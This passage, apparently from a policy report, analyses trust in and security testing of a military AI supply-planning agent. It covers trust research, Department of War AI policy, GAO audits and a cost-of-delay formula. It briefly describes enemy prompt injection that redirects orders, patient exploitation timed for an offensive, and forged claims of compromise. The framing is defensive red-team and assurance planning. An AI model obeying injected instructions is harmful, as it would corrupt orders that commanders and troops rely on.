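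The most pessimistic results come from civilian transport. According to UNSW's *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles* (2025), most people tested in Britain and Japan said they would never ride in a self-driving car again after a hack. The research used videos and simulators, and what people say they would do is a weak guide to what they do. A military planner may also have to use the agent regardless. But the planner can still quietly redo every order, and the headquarters would then be running the agent without benefiting from it.

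### What users need before they rely on AI

Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British think tank RUSI, that better systems would not be enough to earn calibrated trust, though other writers on military AI disagree. In their view, commanders also have to trust the purpose for which a force uses AI, the data that goes in, the process, the output and the organisation around it. They consider the organisation the hardest of these and probably the most important. They argue that headquarters, training and careers would all have to change, and that more human oversight of the technology would not prevent its misuse. They wrote about narrow AI and said little about attackers, but their point about organisations also applies to the planning agent. If a headquarters blames planners for late orders but never for orders they did not read, the planners will learn to rely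 on the agent too much, regardless of any security finding.

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, distinguish two kinds of trust. Soldiers trust a rifle because it behaves predictably. They trust each other because they understand one another's values and reasons, so they can guess what a comrade will do in a situation they never trained for. An autonomous weapon is too unpredictable for the first kind of trust and lacks the human reasons needed for the second. In their slides for *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks conclude that more autonomy leads to less trust, at least for the near future. They suggest using specialist handlers like those who work with military animals, training the system with the whole unit, and changing how such weapons are developed and bought.

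*What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a discussion tool made with the British defence laboratory Dstl, connects these concerns to JSP 936, which requires suitably trained staff, understandable systems and continuing evaluation.

The planning agent avoids part of Roff and Danks's problem because the planners who use it do not have to predict everything the model will write. Conventional software limits what the agent can do, and the planners can trust those limits as they would trust a rifle. For example, they may reasonably rely on the rule that no order leaves without an officer's signature, even while they doubt the route in a particular draft. They need the harder kind of trust only if the headquarters removes the limits.

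Razin and Alexander, writing for military testers, argue that nobody can test trust or trustworthiness without the people who use the system. Trustworthiness depends on the user's goals, the setting and the risk, so it can differ between a planner and a regulator and change over time. They are right about any claim that includes a human check. An agent that produces one bad route in fifty may be trustworthy with a planner who knows the roads well enough to spot it, but dangerous with one who doesn't. Testers can still measure some things without users, such as whether the permission rules block a forbidden request. If they only tested the software and the planner together, they would find it hard to tell which had failed.

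Pfaff, of the US Army War College, departs furthest from reliability as the basis for trust. Reliability is a good standard when an answer can be checked, as when software identifies a vehicle. It works badly for plans and for predictions of an enemy's intentions, because a failed plan may still have been the best one available. Pfaff would therefore ask whether the whole team of people and machines fits its environment. The team should perceive the relevant facts, form plausible explanations of them, and revise those explanations as results come in. Trust would then grow from continual use, much as people come to trust their own senses.

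That describes a good staff well, and it would discourage commanders from treating a high test score as permission to stop thinking. But it does not fully answer the security problem. Trust built through continual peacetime use still reflects only r0. Feedback helps only if it is genuine, and an enemy who can forge delivery notices can also forge some of the feedback. Many facts in a plan also have right answers, such as whether the bridge is open or how many shells a depot holds. Reliability under attack remains a sensible standard for those facts, even if no one can score the whole plan.

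### Attacks aimed at trust itself

An enemy may be able to undermine users' trust in an agent without corrupting it. Ben Fawcett, a former Royal Navy officer who now works for a start-up that makes AI robustness tools, argues in Wavell Room's *Trust in AI for Operations* that attacks on military AI aim to break its users' trust. Once users know that manipulation is possible, they may second-guess or ignore a system that is working correctly. Fawcett's employer would benefit if forces took this threat seriously, but the ransom message in the driving experiment had much the same effect on some drivers.

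Suppose an enemy publishes a fake supply order just before an offensive and claims to have controlled the planning agent for months. The staff cannot immediately disprove this, so they switch the agent off and work by hand. If one planner can finish only six of the eight orders due each shift, as in the earlier example, the enemy has delayed a quarter of them with one forged document.

The enemy could also build trust before exploiting it. An attacker who has found a reliable way to redirect the agent might wait a year before using it, while the planners grow used to good drafts and check fewer of them. In the model, q would be close to zero for that year and close to one on the morning of the attack. The average value of q would be almost useless to the planners, because the enemy chooses the timing.

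A headquarters can prepare for an enemy's false claim to have compromised its AI agent by deciding in advance what would count as evidence of a real compromise, who will look for it and how long they should take. Investigators could compare the published order with the register of orders issued, check the model's fingerprint and run practice problems with known answers. They could also use the security finding to see which attacks the agent has withstood and which parts of the enemy's story are plausible. These checks would not rule out every attack, but together they might give the commander grounds to keep using the agent with tighter permissions instead of abandoning it.

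The planners also need practice. The psychologist Phil Morgan, whose work UNSW describes, says that people revert to their old habits within a month of a one-day security course, and recommends letting them experience simulated attacks safely. For the planning agent, some exercises should include a real injection, some a false claim of compromise and some neither. If every exercise contained an attack, the planners would learn to expect one, and might throw away sound drafts in a war where such attacks were only occasional.

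## Whether demanding security proof slows or speeds trust

Red-team tests, backdoor scans and staff exercises can take months, and the headquarters does without the planning agent during that time. Some officials think this delays the experience that would teach planners to trust the agent, while others think planners will never rely on it properly without proof that it is secure.

### The case for speed

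Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the fullest official case for speed in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a memorandum issued on 9 January. He wrote that "speed wins" and that the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully behave as its users intend.

Delaying an agent's approval can do harm even when nobody notices it. At the rates given earlier, 90 percent of orders are right when prepared by hand and 98 percent are right with an agent that nobody is attacking. A headquarters that issues 16 orders a day would therefore get about 230 more of them wrong over six months without the agent. Officials have a personal reason to be too cautious, because nobody is likely to blame the approval process for those errors, whereas a single order corrupted by an enemy would probably lead to an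 inquiry.

People also learn about a tool by using it. Hegseth wants operators to have AI early, give feedback within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. He also wants the latest models in service within 30 days of public release. Fast adoption can also improve security, because some new models resist planted instructions much better than the ones they replace, and a long test could keep the headquarters on the weaker model.

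An enemy will not wait for the tests to finish. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's top AI officer, who responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." This argument holds even if the agent is unsafe, because a commander can sensibly accept a tool that sometimes fails if working without it would lose more battles.

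Hegseth's memo lists authorisations to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX that the department now treated these barriers as "operational risks". But he also defined responsible AI as truthful AI that the department uses securely and lawfully. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* predicts that the board will shorten testing and authorisation, but that contractors will still face strict cyber-security standards.

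The board cannot waive the security framework or the assessments that Congress ordered, but it could probably waive many of the detailed requirements in the department's testing manual and AI Tailoring Guide, because those are the department's own documents.

### The case for proof first

If an enemy redirected the planning agent during an offensive, commanders might switch off every agent that used the same model. A six-month security test delays deployment, but a breach could keep the agent out of use for years, in addition to the harm from the corrupted orders.

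Clear security requirements can also save time. Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom worked in the Pentagon's AI office, blame slow adoption partly on uncertainty about testing and requirements. They say their framework would speed adoption mainly through clarity and consistency. A developer who knows from the start what evidence the reviewers want can collect it while building the system. Otherwise, the safety, security and legal offices may each ask the developer to repeat a test or write a slightly different report. Kapusta and colleagues do not measure how much time their framework would save, and because it sets no pass mark, some of the uncertainty would remain.

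*Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a commentary from George Washington University's law school, criticises Hegseth's memo for treating oversight and speed as a zero-sum trade-off. It argues that the board makes oversight an exception that officials can negotiate, rather than a baseline. To use waivers well, someone has to know which tests guard against a real danger and which repeat earlier work. The commentary warns that retirements, buyouts and job cuts are removing the acquisition staff who could make that judgement.

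The department's civilian workforce has shrunk. MeriTalk reports that the department approved about 53,200 applications for a voluntary resignation scheme and, because of a hiring freeze, hired about 59,500 fewer civilians in 2025 than in recent years. These figures cover all civilian jobs, so they do not show how many testers or contracting officers left.

The department has argued that proof speeds adoption. In its 2022 strategy for Responsible AI, its programme for making AI safe and trustworthy, the department said that trust would speed adoption by overcoming hesitancy, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Officials told GAO that the programme's central division was supposed to build that trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring.

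### When waiting is worth it

Either side can be right, depending on the system. Let v be the value of one month's use, T the number of months spent waiting, L the direct loss from a serious compromise, and M the months of use lost after one. Waiting costs vT, and a compromise costs L + vM. If testing lowers the chance of a serious compromise by d, the wait is worth it when

d × (L + vM) > vT

The simplest unit is a month of normal use, which makes v equal to 1. Suppose the wait is 6 months, the direct loss is worth 100 months of use, and the headquarters would lose the agent for 24 months after a breach. Then

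d > 6 / (100 + 24) = 0.048

Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if testing lowers the chance of a serious compromise by more than about 4.8 percentage points. If the untested agent has a 10 percent chance of a serious compromise, halving that risk would lower it by 5 points, which just justifies the wait. If testing would remove only a third of the risk, or about 3.3 points, the headquarters should start using the agent now.

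The table shows how the answer changes with the inputs, all of which are illustrative.

| Case | v | T | L | M | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | 1 | 6 | 100 | 24 | 4.8 points |
| Same agent, shorter wait | 1 | 2 | 100 | 24 | 1.6 points |
| Same agent, no direct loss | 1 | 6 | 0 | 24 | 25 points |
| Same agent, ten times as useful | 10 | 6 | 100 | 24 | 17.6 points |
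| Proposing targets | 1 | 6 | 1,000 | 24 | 0.6 points |
| Drafting memos | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 | Impossible |

Delaying the memo assistant for six months does more harm than the compromise that testing might prevent, so the delay would not be justified even if the test removed all the risk. A test lasting a few days might still be justified.

In the case with no direct loss, the only reason to wait for the test is that a breach would set adoption back further. A breach delays adoption by four times as many months as the test. But because the test's delay is certain and a breach is only possible, waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of a breach by more than 25 percentage points. The direct harm from a breach is therefore usually a stronger reason to wait than the loss of later use.

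Hegseth's memo calls for weighing risks "as if we were at war". War could make the agent ten times as useful, which would raise the required fall in risk to 17.6 points. But war would also make a corrupted order more damaging. If the direct loss also rose tenfold, the required fall would return to 4.8 points, so war alone does not justify skipping the test.

The rule leaves out how proof affects people's use of the agent. Suppose a security finding led planners to check the right drafts and stop redoing the others, which raised the agent's monthly value by 20 percent. Over the remaining 30 months of a three-year authorisation, the gain would equal six months of use. That would offset the whole wait even if testing did nothing to lower the risk. This is the most favourable version of the claim that proof speeds trust. The experiments on trust do not test it, because they measure how people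 respond to failures, apologies and explanations, not to a security finding.

### The inputs nobody knows

The fall in risk, d, is the hardest input to estimate because nobody knows how often an enemy will attack or with what methods. Testing lowers the risk only if engineers fix the faults it finds or officials refuse to use the agent.

The value of a month's use is not much better known. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) reports Emil Michael's claim that AI cut the work on a congressional report from 200 hours to five. That is a large saving, but it is little help in estimating the value of better ammunition orders.

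The direct loss could range from a late convoy to a lost battle. With the other inputs as in the first row of the table, a loss worth 10 months of use would require risk to fall by 17.6 points, while a loss worth 1,000 months would require a fall of only 0.6 points. Two careful officials who value the loss differently could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

Two cases give some evidence of how long an interruption might last. The Army said many of the fixes to its NGC2 prototype took days or weeks, and the department took about seven months to replace Anthropic's models after the legal dispute. Neither case followed a known enemy attack, but both suggest that 24 months may be too long. Using seven months instead would raise the required fall only from 4.8 to 5.6 points, because the direct loss is much larger.

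The length of the wait is the easiest input to estimate and the only one officials can change directly, by hiring testers or simplifying reviews.

### What the growth of GenAI.mil shows

The growth of GenAI.mil seems at first to be strong evidence that demanding security proof speeds trust. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. DefenseScoop reported 1.1 million users of the portal about two months after its launch. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave an official figure of over 1.6 million on 26 June 2026, and the total had passed 1.7 million by 31 August, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*.

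These figures count everyone who has ever used the portal. A senior official told Harper's conference audience in September that about half a million people used generative AI almost every day. Other counts are hard to reconcile with these. The Next Web reports 1.5 million daily users in June, and Graham's headline figure of 2 million in one week is higher than the total officials gave at about the same time.

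The department achieved this growth under a security standard, since Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok all hold Impact Level 5 accreditation. Michael also partly blamed low early use on confusion about where to find the tool and what it was for. "The rules were unclear, so we just blew through that," he said. The Next Web credits the later growth partly to clearer directives. That supports Kapusta and colleagues' point about clarity, although the directives covered what people could do with the portal, not how secure it was. Better models and familiarity with chatbots at home probably helped too.

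User numbers also do not show whether people trust the portal to the right degree. Most of the work done on it is administrative, and the department has not published error rates. Even if an agent wrote job descriptions very well, that would be weak evidence of how it performs under attack.

### What auditors found in October 2026

The Responsible AI programme was short of staff while GenAI.mil was growing. According to Military Times, GAO found that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. A council for sharing solutions across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they faced during that gap.

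GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools for recognising targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that six had identified risks in operational use. A team that looks carefully will find more risks, so this is not a failure rate. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the programme's principles. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. This is more worrying for security, because without monitoring a headquarters may not learn that its test results are out of date.

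According to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned Bot Mutiny news report, some of the projects were at an early stage, and GAO does not treat the ten as representative. The report also describes a Marine Corps complaint that the programme's tools were unavailable on classified networks, where the department now plans to expand its use of AI.

The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. GAO warned that both problems could slow the fielding of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. GAO did not measure any resulting delay. More than a million people used AI for office work while seven posts were empty, so that kind of adoption does not require a well-staffed assurance programme. Higher-consequence projects may depend on one more. Responsible AI also covers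 ethics and legal oversight, so GAO's findings are only indirect evidence about security testing.

### The halt in supplier certification

In July 2026, the department suspended the second phase of its supplier certification scheme, CMMC, giving up some independent security evidence for speed. From 10 November, many companies that handle sensitive unclassified information would have needed certification from outside assessors. Some small suppliers had complained of compliance costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for audits, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*. The department argued that the scheme was driving innovative companies out of defence work.

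Several kinds of delay contributed to the halt. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions a shortage of assessors as well as the cost. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that many companies were struggling to meet standards that already applied to them.

The rules had also kept changing. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* reports that the department introduced the scheme with five levels in 2020, cut them to three in 2021, and then left implementation largely on hold until late 2025. Suppliers lost nothing by waiting, and those that prepared early may have had to redo some of the work.

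The halt left the security standard unchanged. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* explains that companies must still implement the same safeguards, assess themselves and report incidents. A supplier without adequate encryption still has to install it, saving only the audit fee and the wait for an assessor. The department, however, has to rely more on self-assessment.

The department planned a 60-day review, and the suspension was still in force on 31 August, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). It is too early to tell whether the suspension brought suppliers back or made breaches more common.

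### Different causes of delay

A waiver removes any of these delays, but it is a good remedy for only some of them.

| Cause of delay | Example | Better remedy | Effect of a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work needed to meet the standard | Testers make thousands of attacks on the agent | Automate some attacks, or restrict the agent so that it needs less testing | The headquarters loses the evidence |
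| Too few testers | The agent waits four months for a two-month test | Train more testers and put high-consequence systems first | The headquarters loses the evidence along with the queue |
| Unclear or changing rules | A supplier prepares for a certificate that the department redesigns | Publish stable requirements and pass marks | One project escapes, but the next has the same problem |
| Repeated reviews | Two services ask for the same test in different formats | Accept each other's evidence | Little harm, if the uses are really the same |

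In the table's second example, the headquarters waits six months, four in a queue and two while testing produces evidence. Without the queue, testing would need to cut risk by only 1.6 points, rather than 4.8, to justify the wait. A shortage of testers therefore delays good systems and makes testing seem not worth the wait.

Testers can also start earlier. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that GAO compared the Pentagon's weapon testing with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early and test in repeated rounds. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. A red team could attack the planning agent while engineers are still connecting its databases, when faults are cheaper to fix.

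Hegseth's 30-day target for new models shows how much testing capacity matters. The earlier example of a long enemy campaign required 11,700 test attempts. Finishing them in 30 days would take 390 a day, almost twice the earlier rate of 200. Automated tools could probably manage that, but skilled people inventing new attacks cannot simply work twice as fast. If the target leaves them too little time, the headquarters could keep using the old model for ammunition orders and try the new one on memos.

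MeriTalk's *The Pentagon’s Push From Lab to Operational AI* describes a survey in which 44 percent of defence IT leaders named insufficient cyber-security planning as a top reason for stalled AI projects, and 43 percent named governance and compliance. Only 27 percent of agencies had an approved framework for governing AI. These are opinions collected by a trade publisher, but they suggest that poor security planning holds projects back about as often as governance and compliance do.

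### The duty to count the cost of delay

In section 1513, the U.S. Congress required the Secretary, when turning the new AI security framework into contract requirements, to weigh the costs of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefits of reducing security risks. The requirements must, as far as feasible, let officials examine these trade-offs openly. They must also fit the work each company does, so a company that only hosts a model should not face every rule written for the company that trained it.

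The law gives no method or weights, but the decision rule could supply the method. Suppose a new control on access to model weights would delay the planning agent by one month. If the losses are the same as before, the control would have to lower the chance of a serious compromise by about 0.8 percentage points to be worth the delay. Officials could publish that figure, or keep it in a classified record, and explain why they think the control meets it.

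This duty does not allow the department to drop security requirements altogether, because the same section orders it to impose them. It applies to requirements for contractors, not to the decision to authorise a particular agent. But it does require a comparison, and Hegseth's memo states in advance which side outweighs the other. If officials applied that statement to every control, the comparison Congress ordered would become a formality.

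Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, sees a similar tension between the memo and the AI assessments that Congress ordered in section 1533, which officials might carry out with less emphasis on safety than the law suggests. Kraus finds the memo and the law closer on cyber security, because Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes secure use. Three Democratic senators, however, expressed concern in a letter of 21 September that agencies had put rapid adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance, Military Times reports.

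### Starting with low-consequence work

A headquarters could introduce the agent in stages, starting with low-consequence roles while red teams attack the version intended for supply planning. The agent might begin by taking meeting notes, with no access to the stock database. It could then draft supply orders that nobody issues, so that planners can compare them with their own. Next it would place real orders, starting with office supplies and ending with ammunition. Each step would depend on test results for that role.

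Introducing the agent in stages reduces the value lost during the wait. If the early roles provide 40 percent of the agent's normal value, waiting six months to use it for ammunition loses the equivalent of 3.6 months of value instead of six. The risk reduction needed to justify the wait falls from 4.8 to 2.9 points. Planners also learn the agent's ordinary faults, and testers can attack realistic reports and a memory built up through regular use.

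GenAI.mil has followed roughly this order. The department began with unclassified office work, and Harper reports that it plans to extend the latest models to secret and top-secret networks. However, in its public announcements, the department has not made that expansion conditional on adversarial tests. If it moves to the next role on a fixed date regardless of what testers find, it will gain experience from the early stages but no protection.

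The early roles carry some risk. A role should count as "low-consequence" only if neither the agent's task nor its access could cause serious harm. An enemy could also use the unclassified version to practice attacks on the version that plans ammunition.

### When a pilot becomes permanent

Temporary arrangements tend to last, as the Australian air force's run of provisional authorisations showed. In MeriTalk's survey, 88 percent of respondents said their organisation was more likely to start a new pilot than to expand an existing one. That doesn't necessarily mean pilots are short-lived, because a pilot can continue indefinitely without expanding. New pilots also give testers more systems to track.

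A pilot project becomes harder to stop as people come to depend on it. Suppose the headquarters cuts planning posts after the agent arrives, so that each month without it now does three times as much harm. With v = 3 and the other inputs unchanged, a six-month pause for testing is worth it only if it lowers the risk by about 10.5 points. Before the agent arrived, a reduction of 4.8 points would have justified the same delay, and the agent has become no safer since.

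Hegseth's strategy could strengthen this effect. It bases future funding mainly on measures of use and mission impact, so a popular pilot could attract more money before security testers have finished attacking it.

The headquarters can reduce the problem by setting the terms for ending the pilot before it begins. The authorising official could write down which test results would allow the agent to move to its next role and which would end the pilot. Administrators could give the agent's accounts an expiry date that the server enforces, so the agent stops unless the official signs again. The headquarters could also keep its planning posts until testing is complete, which would make it much easier to switch the agent off.

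In the middle of an operation, a commander will probably ask for an extension and get it. Requiring someone more senior to sign each extension would at least stop the same busy official from renewing the pilot indefinitely.
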